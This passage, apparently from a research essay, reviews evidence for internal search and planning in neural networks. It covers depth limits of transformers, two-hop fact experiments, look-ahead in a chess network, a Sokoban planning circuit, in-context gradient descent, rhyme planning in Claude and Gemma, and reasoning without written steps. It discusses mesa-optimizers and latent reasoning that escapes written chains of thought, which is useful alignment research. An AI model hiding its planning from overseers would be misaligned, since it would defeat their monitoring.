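The assumption about precision matters little, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to levels of precision far beyond anything practical. Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If they are right, designs that avoid these limits will lose some of the parallelism that made it possible to train networks at today's scale.

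### One set of weights, many positions

A transformer layer applies the same weights at every token position, so Sunshine's statement that a forward pass uses each weight only once is not quite accurate. With an input of 1,000 tokens, the layer uses each weight about 1,000 times. If the activations at different positions represented different candidates, one copy of an evaluator could score all of them at once, and attention in a later layer could pick out the best. In the invented network, 15 rounds, each with its own copy of the evaluator, would allow 15,000 evaluations.

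The transformer cannot reuse weights in series, meaning it cannot send the result of an evaluation back through the weights that produced it. A wide, shallow search therefore needs far fewer weights than a narrow, deep one. Even the wide search faces practical obstacles in a language model, because each position must already represent a token and make a prediction, and can only draw on the positions before it.

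Good heuristics also reduce the number of rounds a search needs, and Millidge notes that learned ones make planners vastly more efficient. A network that used them internally might achieve a lot in three or four rounds. But heuristics specific to one kind of problem make the procedure less compact.

Optimisation may not need a loop at all. The expression $ax^2 + bx + c$, with $a$ positive, is smallest at

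$$x = -\frac{b}{2a}.$$

A network that computes this formula finds the best answer for any new $a$, $b$ and $c$ without comparing candidates. The idea that search requires a loop comes largely from algorithms for exploring graphs. Nobody knows whether some of the many possible networks without loops contain similar shortcuts for planning. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rule out inner search in a transformer, but it isn't a reason to expect it.

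### Does gradient descent change one weight at a time?

Sunshine also writes that it would take a big coincidence for many weights to form a coordinated loop, because gradient descent improves each weight "one at a time". This misdescribes gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights together at every step.

The difference matters for copies that have to agree. Suppose two layers each store a number, $a$ and $b$, and the network's error is

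$$E = (2 - a - b)^2 + 100(a - b)^2.$$

The first term is smallest when the numbers add up to 2, and the second heavily penalizes any mismatch. If both numbers start at zero, the error is 4. A mutation that raises only $a$ to 0.1 increases the error to 4.61, while raising both to 0.1 reduces it to 3.24. The slope is the same for $a$ and $b$, so gradient descent raises them by equal amounts and the copies stay matched. Natural selection would need two mutations at once, or much smaller mutations.

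One version of the objection remains, which is Hubinger and colleagues' warning that search may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. But an unrolled loop can develop one step at a time. One commenter on Sunshine's post pointed out that if a single optimisation step reduces the error, training will reinforce it even when no other layer does anything similar. A second step can then improve on the first.

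Each of those steps still has to be learned separately, because nothing in the architecture passes what layer 10 learns on to layer 30. Researchers have used a much simpler task than search to test how much of a handicap this is. In that task, a network looks up one fact and then uses the answer to look up another.

### Learning the same facts twice

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue et al., 2024) trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. With real facts, the task would be to learn that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, then complete the sentence "Barack's wife was born in". The network has to answer in a single forward pass, without writing down "Michelle".

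The main experiment used 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The network trained on every individual fact and on many two-step questions built from only 95% of the facts. One test used new two-step questions about facts that had appeared in other two-step questions. The other used two-step questions about the remaining 5%, which the network had seen only on their own.

An eight-layer transformer fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then its accuracy on the new questions in the first test had never exceeded 9.2%. With about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. This delayed success, long after a network has memorised its training data, is called grokking. In the second test the network never improved, even after 2 million steps. Larger models learned faster but failed in the same way.

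To find out why, Wang and colleagues translated the network's intermediate activations into the tokens they most resembled. They also replaced some activations with ones from a different question to see which affected the answer. The lower layers looked up the first fact and represented the entity that links the two facts, "Michelle" in the example. The upper layers then looked up the second fact. Since the upper layers cannot look up facts stored in the lower ones, they needed their own copy of every fact that served as a second step.

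This is a small example of the unrolled loop, with two rounds and two copies. The failure occurred because the remaining 5% of facts never served as a second step in training, so nothing in training led the network to copy them into the upper layers. The network still found the right entity in the middle layers but could not complete the second step.

The experiment also gives some support to the compression argument. Memorising everything would mean storing about 314,000 items (40,000 facts and 273,600 two-step answers). The general method needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. The network eventually switched to the general method even though it required duplicate facts, and it switched sooner with stronger weight decay. This fits Vendrov's view that weight decay pushes networks towards simple solutions.

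Wang and colleagues then made the first four layers and the last four share the same weights, which turns the network into a four-layer block that runs twice. This network did learn to answer questions about the remaining 5%, although much more slowly than it learned the others.

An ordinary transformer succeeded on a different task, comparing two entities, for example by age. The two lookups in this task do not depend on each other. The network did both at the same time in its lower layers, at two token positions, so it needed only one copy of the facts. It could also compare entities whose facts had never appeared in a comparison during training. Weight reuse across positions can therefore substitute for a loop, but only when the steps can run in parallel.

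The small transformer's success on a harder version of the comparison task is a clear case of amortised optimisation, though it can look like search. The researchers withheld some entities' ages and gave only comparisons with other entities, so a proof had to go through the right two intermediaries among hundreds of facts. The transformer answered 99.3% of the questions correctly. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts, got at most 37.3%, where guessing would give about a third. The small transformer did not search for a proof each time, because during training it had worked out most of the missing ages and stored them in its weights.

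### Later tests of sharing weights

Several groups have since repeated the two-step experiment. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, used a dataset of the same size and again found that an eight-layer transformer scored zero on the facts it had never had to combine. A four-layer block that ran twice learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the training data. Running the block four times reduced this to 2,000 passes and also shortened the total training time.

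The same researchers also tested longer chains of facts. Their looped network took more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of four, but then learned chains of up to 19 with comparatively little extra training, as one would expect if it had found a rule it could reapply. A network trained with eight loops on chains of up to 16 facts could follow chains of 24 when it was allowed more loops after training, but its predictions got worse if it looped for too long.

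Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two steps more carefully in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. Their ordinary transformer handled an unfamiliar fact in the first step and failed only when the second was unfamiliar. They explain the failure slightly differently. When the network learns a single fact, its lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn that answer into an output and are not trained to look up facts about an entity.

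When Zhang and colleagues shared weights between the lower and upper layers, accuracy rose from near chance to 97% for questions with an unfamiliar second fact, and to 84% when both facts were unfamiliar. With facts from Wikidata written in English, the figures were 79% and 66%. Results also improved substantially when they kept the ordinary architecture and gave the upper layers extra training on individual facts, presented as internal activations instead of tokens. An ordinary transformer can evidently hold the second copy, but normal training does not always produce it.

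Sharing weights does not always work well either. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a network with two loops learned two-step inference, but its accuracy was far from perfect, especially on facts that were never combined in training. Part of the reason may be that its training data had only two two-step questions for each fact that it was trained to combine, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that even a network that shares weights and has learned the general method may not apply it to new facts as expected.

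Together these experiments are good evidence for a limited version of Sunshine's argument. What a transformer learns at one depth is not automatically available at another, and this hurts it on combinations that training did not cover. They are weaker evidence about search, because the networks are tiny and looking up a fact does not involve weighing options. A network may also rarely need a particular fact as a second step, whereas it would use a good evaluator at every depth on a great many problems, so training would have far more opportunity to build a copy of the evaluator at each depth.

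Transformers do worst on tasks in which every step depends on the one before. One such task is tracking the arrangement of five objects as they are swapped two at a time. An ordinary transformer tends to pass the updated arrangement to a deeper layer after each swap, and eventually it runs out of layers. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that feeds its final result for each token into the processing of the next, so the chain of computation grows with the input. On sequences eight times as long as those in training, this network gave the correct final arrangement 97% of the time. An ordinary transformer was correct less than 1% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing among the 120 possible arrangements.

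The improvement came with a loss of parallelism, as Merrill and Sabharwal had predicted. To recover some of it, the researchers fed the result back only once every four tokens. The network could still tell with 99% accuracy whether a string of 64 bits contained an odd number of ones, but its accuracy on sequences of 64 in the swapping task fell from 100% to 20%.

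## What search has been found in networks trained on a single task?

Looking up facts and swapping objects both take several steps in order, but neither involves choosing between plans. Researchers have looked for something closer to search in networks trained to play chess, solve box-pushing puzzles, fit rules to data or find routes through graphs. Each network has a single task, and most are tiny, so researchers can inspect them much more closely than a large language model.

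Four questions make the results easier to compare. Does the network weigh alternatives against each other, as Vendrov's definition of search requires? Can it plan for a different goal when given one, as Wentworth's requires? Does it run one stored procedure repeatedly, which would make the search compact? And does the procedure work outside the training task?

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero's network plays well even without the tree search, as its tournament rating showed. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network looks ahead internally. They left out the tree search, so every move came from a single forward pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token.

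Even strong players handle many positions by intuition, so the team selected positions where looking ahead should matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has one winning move and a best line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as a move. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. White plays the knight move to set up the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should represent h4 before it moves the knight to g6.

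The researchers used two standard methods. One was probing, which means training a small, simple model to predict some fact from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that fact in an easily readable form. Their probe took the landing square of the first move (g6 in the example) and predicted the landing square of the third (h4). Using the activations after layer 12, it was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so it could not have been working out the answers by itself.

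A network may contain information that has no effect on its output, so the researchers use activation patching to test whether the information matters. They run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece moved, in which the winning move is no longer best. They then rerun the original puzzle, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the probability of the original winning move falls, the original activations contained information that the network needed to choose it.

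In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move had a large effect, on average equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the landing square of the first move and the square the researchers had altered, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

The team also found one path that the information takes. Each layer runs 24 attention operations, called heads, in parallel. One head in layer 12 often passes information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. The team set this single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability the network gives the correct move. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero did much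 less damage. Other heads follow the ways that knights, bishops or rooks move, and seem to compute which moves a piece could make from its future square.

This is strong evidence that Leela's network represents a future move and uses it, at least in difficult puzzles chosen for the test. It is weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

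Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this using 609 puzzles in which the same network gave roughly even odds to two different first moves. Patching the third move of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines by where they lead. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, although the probe was not very accurate that far ahead. The head in layer 12 responded to the same patterns of squares whether they occurred in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, so the network does not seem to have a separate mechanism for each distance.

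Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Patching the opponent's replies also had no significant direct effect in either study, which is odd because a normal chess search depends on them. Jenner and colleagues suggest the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

Unlike a search program, Leela's network doesn't always play the best plan it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used a method called the logit lens, which feeds activations from each layer to the output stage to show which move the network would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Playing strength rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1117 after the twelfth and 2268 after the last.

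Using Jenner and colleagues' selection rules, the team found 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the winning move first in some middle layer but not in its final output, compared with 23,601 that it solved. About 87% of these "forgotten" solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the forgotten puzzles the network made a quiet move instead.

Look-ahead was still working in these positions. Probes could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles, and cutting the connection in layer 12 still made the correct move less likely. But the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This preference is usually sensible, but it is wrong when the winning move gives away a piece. To test this explanation, the researchers shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer in a direction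 that gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000, but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than uncover answers that some layer had already found. Bolder play probably helps with puzzles in general, because they often reward sacrifices.

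Even so, look-ahead is clearly only one of several influences on the move. The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. In those puzzles, a program that ran the network on both resulting positions and compared the estimates would have found the better move, which a single forward pass missed.

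### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares, usually four of each in these studies. The player cannot pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have most closely studied a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which learned the game by trial and error without being given the rules or a search program. The network is recurrent. Its three layers run three times before every move, with the same weights each time, and its activations carry over to the next move.

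In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own steps. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets long before the agent made the moves. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a short but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it.

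The researchers then edited these plans. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally took the short one. When they added the probes' directions to the activations, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size made it take the long route in at most about a third of cases.

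Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on harder, standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. Editing the plan was harder on these levels. Edits changed a box's direction as intended in 49% of cases, partly because the network resisted changes that would get the box stuck.

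Extra time improves the agent's plans. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 more runs through its layers, and the probes' predictions of what it would later do became steadily more accurate. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, six such thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly with more than 16. The benefit was greatest on levels with long solutions. When the agent needed the extra steps to solve a level but didn't get them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes.

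The agent also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, even though each step slightly reduces its reward, and its plan improves faster while it does so. When the agent was given six thinking steps, about 75% of these early circles disappeared.

### A planning algorithm in the weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this planning to particular weights. The DRC's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, the numbers represent future moves. A high number for a square in a "box down" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it down.

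Suppose a box has to go several squares down and several right, with nothing in the way. The DRC updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Some kernels respond to boxes and put positive values next to the box in the "down" and "right" channels. Others respond to targets and mark the squares from which a box could enter the target.

Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these fragments square by square. A "down" value next to the box produces another "down" value on the square below. A matching set of kernels works backward from the target. Because both ends grow at once, they meet in about half the rounds one end would need alone. A path turns a corner when a value passes from one direction's channel to another's. The kernels that do this have smaller weights, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it.

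Walls produce negative values, which keep the path from running through them. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along the path, so a route that ends at a wall weakens and a side branch can replace it. This is a form of backtracking that needs no separate mechanism.

In the example, going down first and going right first are equally good, and both routes appear at the beginning. But values for different directions on the same square suppress each other, so a slight lead for one route soon grows until the other vanishes. The channels for the agent's own movement then copy the box's path, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand, and a few other channels pick out the next step. After each step, the network receives the new board and deletes the part of the plan it has carried out.

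The researchers tested each part of this account by intervening on the network. Wiping what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When they removed the connections through which directions suppress each other, both routes remained. In one level, making the values at a wall positive stopped the backtracking, and the network planned a route through the wall. Four other networks trained from different random starting weights developed the same main parts. The account does not yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

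This procedure is also compact. The network has 1.29 million weights, and about 800,000 of them belong to the final stage, which turns the finished plan into a move. That leaves fewer than 500,000 to do the planning for any possible level of the game.

The network can also solve some boards larger than those used in training, which were all 10 by 10 squares with four boxes. After the 2024 team replaced the final stage, which only accepts 10 by 10 boards, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It failed on long zigzag corridors of 16 by 16 squares or more, because the values in the path channels fade with distance. Multiplying some of the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. This works because the same few kernels extend the path at every distance.

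Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned measure of value. The planning process is well supported. The measure of value is more debatable, because the numbers in the path channels both represent the plan and determine which plan the network chooses. They do not directly reflect a route's length, even though the training reward penalized every step. The network tends to choose the route that connects first, which is usually the shorter one. In one test, the researchers gave the network two partly finished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one.

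In 2024, several of the same researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by generating whole plans and picking the one with the highest value. They found no value attached to each plan, and the levels where the DRC needed more thinking time were not the ones where A* had to do more work. The later account helps explain this, because it describes routes that compete square by square and never receive an overall score. Whether that counts as search depends on whether the definition requires such a score.

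### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Fitting a rule to data is a kind of optimisation, as choosing a plan is. A transformer may do it when it learns from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) studied how this works in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They gave small transformers pairs of inputs and answers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, that followed a hidden rule $y = Wx$. The network had to predict the answer for a new input. The rule was different every time, so the network could not memorise it.

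The usual way to find $W$ is to minimise the squared error over the $N$ examples:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2.$$

If $W$ starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ leads to the prediction

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{new}}).$$

An attention layer can calculate this directly by comparing the new input with each earlier one and adding up the earlier answers, weighted by how well the inputs match. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Half of that is 15, and 0.4 times 15 is 6, which is the right answer for the rule $y = 2x$.

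The researchers trained a single attention layer without the softmax, which normally turns match scores into proportions. The layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the formula after rescaling. Both did worse on inputs outside the training range, but the layer still behaved like gradient descent there.

Deeper networks matched several steps of an improved form of gradient descent. A looped network that applied the same weights twice matched it especially well. A five-layer network with separate weights in each layer did too, but only after the researchers fitted a separate step size for each layer. So training can produce an unrolled loop, at least on a task where every extra step immediately reduces the error.

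These networks were trained specifically to learn from examples, unlike language models. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) therefore trained transformers, including ones with standard attention, to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers. As the sequences got longer, the errors of a three-layer and a seven-layer network fell almost exactly as they would with three and seven steps of the optimisation method the researchers proposed. A formula with 0.5% as many parameters gave nearly the same results as a simplified six-layer network. Training had found a solution that can be described far more briefly than by listing the network's weights, much as one would expect from the argument from compression.

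The evidence for language models is much weaker. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that the networks in the 2022 study and others like it were trained for the ability the research was meant to explain, and that the weights constructed by hand in this research have properties unlike those of real language models. They compared learning from examples with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The two changed the model's predictions in different ways, and the results of the comparison varied with the dataset and the number of examples. They concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

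The 2023 experiments partly resolve the first objection, but only for artificial sequences. Shen and colleagues' results do not rule out every kind of internal optimisation. A language model might still fit a small internal rule to its examples without imitating what gradient descent would do to the whole model.

In any case, fitting a rule in this way is a narrow kind of optimisation. The network improves one solution step by step rather than comparing several. New examples change the rule it fits, but the aim of minimising squared error is built into its weights.

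### Finding routes through graphs

Finding a route through a graph is closer to textbook search, and researchers can generate as many examples as they like. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. The input lists the connections between points, a start and a goal, and the network has to find a route from the start to the goal.

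With the right mix of training examples, the transformers learned to search. For each point in the graph, the network works out which other points can be reached from it. Each layer enlarges these sets by combining them. As with the table of distances in the previous section, the search distance can double with each layer, so the network can search many more steps than it has layers.

But the transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not solve the problem. Saparov and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models will not automatically search reliably. The obstacle seems to be training, since the search method itself needs few layers. Small networks trained from scratch on one artificial task are a limited guide to large language models, but these networks did have unlimited, well-chosen training data.

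### Scoring the four cases

| Network | Compares alternatives? | Can take a new goal? | Reuses one procedure? | Works beyond its training? | Recurrent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's chess network | Probably, in some positions | Not shown | Partly | Not tested outside chess | No |
| Sokoban DRC | Yes, through competing routes | New target squares only | Yes | Larger levels, more boxes | Yes |
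| Regression transformers | No | New data, same objective | In looped versions | Some new kinds of input | Some |
| Graph-search transformers | Explores many routes, without ranking them | New start and goal points | Across points, but not across layers | Hard to train even on larger graphs | No |

None of these networks has general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense. The Sokoban and graph networks can take a new goal only if it is the kind they were trained on. Moving the targets in Sokoban changes the plan, because the backward paths start from the target squares. But the kernels that detect those squares are part of the weights, and nobody has shown that the network could plan for a different kind of goal, such as trapping a box in a corner. The graph networks are the most flexible, since many planning problems are equivalent to finding a route through a graph, but something else would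 have to translate each problem into a graph first.

These results are only weak evidence about language models. A network trained on one task gains nothing from a search procedure's ability to handle other tasks. Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be worthwhile when training covers many different situations, and language models train on far more varied material than any of these networks.

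The only network that clearly reuses a whole planning procedure is recurrent, and its architecture nearly forces this reuse because the same weights run on every pass. Some planning is possible without recurrence. Leela's network looks ahead without it, and a ResNet, an ordinary layered network with separate weights in each layer, may do so too. In ResNets trained on Sokoban, both Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues found plans that influence the moves. Such a network cannot improve its plan with extra passes over the same board, because it has no memory of earlier passes and each one gives exactly the same result.

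## What planning has been found inside language models?

Researchers have found pieces of planning inside language models, mostly in models that continue a text or answer without first writing out reasoning. Nobody has traced a complete planning procedure through a language model's weights, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for much of the Sokoban agent.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

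In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen "rabbit" first and written a line that led to it.

The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed to suit. The same kind of intervention at other tokens had no effect.

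The team then took 25 random poems and inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended the next line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model had written about the peaceful night, but with "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan or their method missed some of the plans.

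This is planning in the everyday sense of choosing a goal and then working out how to reach it. The plan also remains available after the forward pass that produced it, because later passes can attend to the activations at the line break. Search in Vendrov's sense would mean working out one line ending in "rabbit" and another ending in "habit", judging both and keeping the better one. Both words were active at once in Claude, but the experiment does not show that the model compared the lines they would lead to. "Rabbit" may have been the stronger candidate simply because the first line mentions a carrot.

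### A test for planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a test that distinguishes planning from improvising and works on other kinds of text. To count as part of a plan for a later token, a feature must point to that token when read with the logit lens. Subtracting the feature early on must also change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the planned token from the output. If the feature matters only just before the model produces the token, the model is improvising.

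The researchers tried this on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. With 26 layers and 16,000 features per layer, a 100-token text gives about 42 million combinations of layer, feature and token to check. They therefore kept only the 20,000 to 30,000 that were enough to recover at least 60% of the original prediction, and tested related features in groups.

Given the carrot line, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues from the sound of the first line and from the phrase "had to grab" seem to have combined. A good rhyme is therefore not evidence of a plan, since two models can produce good rhymes in different ways.

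On short programming tasks, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next. One task was to calculate the $n$th tetrahedral number, which is

$$\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}.$$

When Gemma was about to write the first bracket of this formula, a feature for the 2 in $n+2$ was already active. Subtracting that feature made the model start on a different solution, which failed the task's tests. This meets the definition of planning, but Gemma may only have recognised which formula the task needed. Recalling a formula is amortised optimisation, which doesn't require search.

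Nainani and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma that had not been trained to follow instructions. It still solved the tasks on which the instruction-trained version improvised, but did worse on those that involved planning. Instruction training seems to improve plans that the model could already form.

### How far ahead, and how many branches

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) investigates two properties of a good planner, horizon and branch awareness. Horizon is how far beyond the next token the planner's computations extend, and branch awareness is whether it keeps track of several possible continuations before committing to one.

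They did not look for particular features. They trained a second network to summarise a group of activations as one of a limited number of codes, then measured how much one code reveals about another. If $A$ is the code for the activations before the model answers and $B$ is the code for those at some later token, their mutual information is

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

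Suppose each code has two equally common values. If the two codes always match, knowing $A$ provides one bit of information about $B$. If they match three quarters of the time, it provides 0.19 bits, and if they match half the time, it provides none.

The researchers applied this to an artificial grammar, path-finding problems and ordinary text. The activations before the answer contained information about tokens well beyond the next one when the task required looking further ahead, but mostly about the next token or so when only local syntax mattered. Training a model to predict several tokens at once made only a modest difference, though one might expect it to encourage foresight.

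The models also retained information about correct answers they did not give, and how much they retained varied with the task's difficulty and the model's quality. This is closer to Vendrov's kind of search than the rhyme experiment is, but a model can represent two good answers without weighing one against the other. The method cannot determine whether the models weigh them, because it measures averages over many texts and does not show what a model does with the information. Its scores also depend on how many codes the researchers allow, so a score is meaningful only when compared with others from the same experiment.

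### Do larger models plan more?

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning beyond Claude, across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions. In the questions, a plan can show in the choice between "a" and "an", because a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the same kind of clue in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and found that planning ability grew with size. The models that planned had features for a word such as "accountant" that made them write "an" instead of "a". Models with 4 to 8 billion weights had the beginnings of this mechanism. But even the large models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets, although they often identified a rhyme early.

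Ma and Rui give a reason to be careful about such results in *Where's the Plan?*, which studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of more than ten sizes. At the end of the first line, probes could read information about the coming rhyme in all three families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But patching the activations there showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. *What's the plan?* had instead steered its models by adding a signal to their activations. Steering shows that a model can use such a signal, whereas patching tests whether it normally does, so the two papers may disagree less than they appear to.

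Larger models seem to represent more about upcoming text, but it is less clear how much they use this information. The plans found also extend at most to the end of a line. The models studied are small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about how far ahead the leading models can plan.

### Answering without written steps

Researchers also measure internal reasoning by asking a model questions that take several steps and making it answer immediately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a transformer needs a second copy of any fact it uses as a second step. A model has probably learned the copies it needs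 of real facts, because ordinary text uses them in many ways, but it may store a newly learned fact at only one depth.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested newer models on real facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026). One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. To answer it, the model has to work out that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, without writing down the 86. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse.

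Greenblatt also asked models to answer mathematics problems immediately. Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them, and it did better when irrelevant text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, came between the problem and the answer. The wording that introduced this text hardly mattered. Each extra number gives the network another position at which to compute, so it can do more work in parallel without adding serial depth. The improvement suggests that depth is not the only thing limiting these models.

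Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) used 43 benchmarks to track how well models perform tasks without written reasoning. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. This horizon has doubled roughly once a year, or every 246 to 387 days depending on the subject. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. Over two years, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 4 and 16, respectively. According to Redwood Research, the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

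The ability is therefore growing, but time horizons can overstate it, because some of the questions test recall and a task that takes a person several minutes may take a network only a few serial steps. There are also surprising gaps. A commenter on the forum version of the study reported that GPT-5.5 cannot reliably count down while replacing every multiple of 7 with another word, even with numbers below 100.

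### A shared workspace

To answer a two-step question in a single pass, a network has to make the result of the first step available to whatever carries out the second. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that Claude models often do this through a small set of shared representations. They compare these to the global workspace in neuroscience, a proposed mechanism by which the brain broadcasts a few selected pieces of information to many specialised processes.

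Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a set of activations would make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$. The lens for that layer is the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

which records how a small change in layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, averaged over 1,000 texts. Multiplying a set of activations by this matrix, and reading the result as if it were the network's final layer, gives a ranked list of words.

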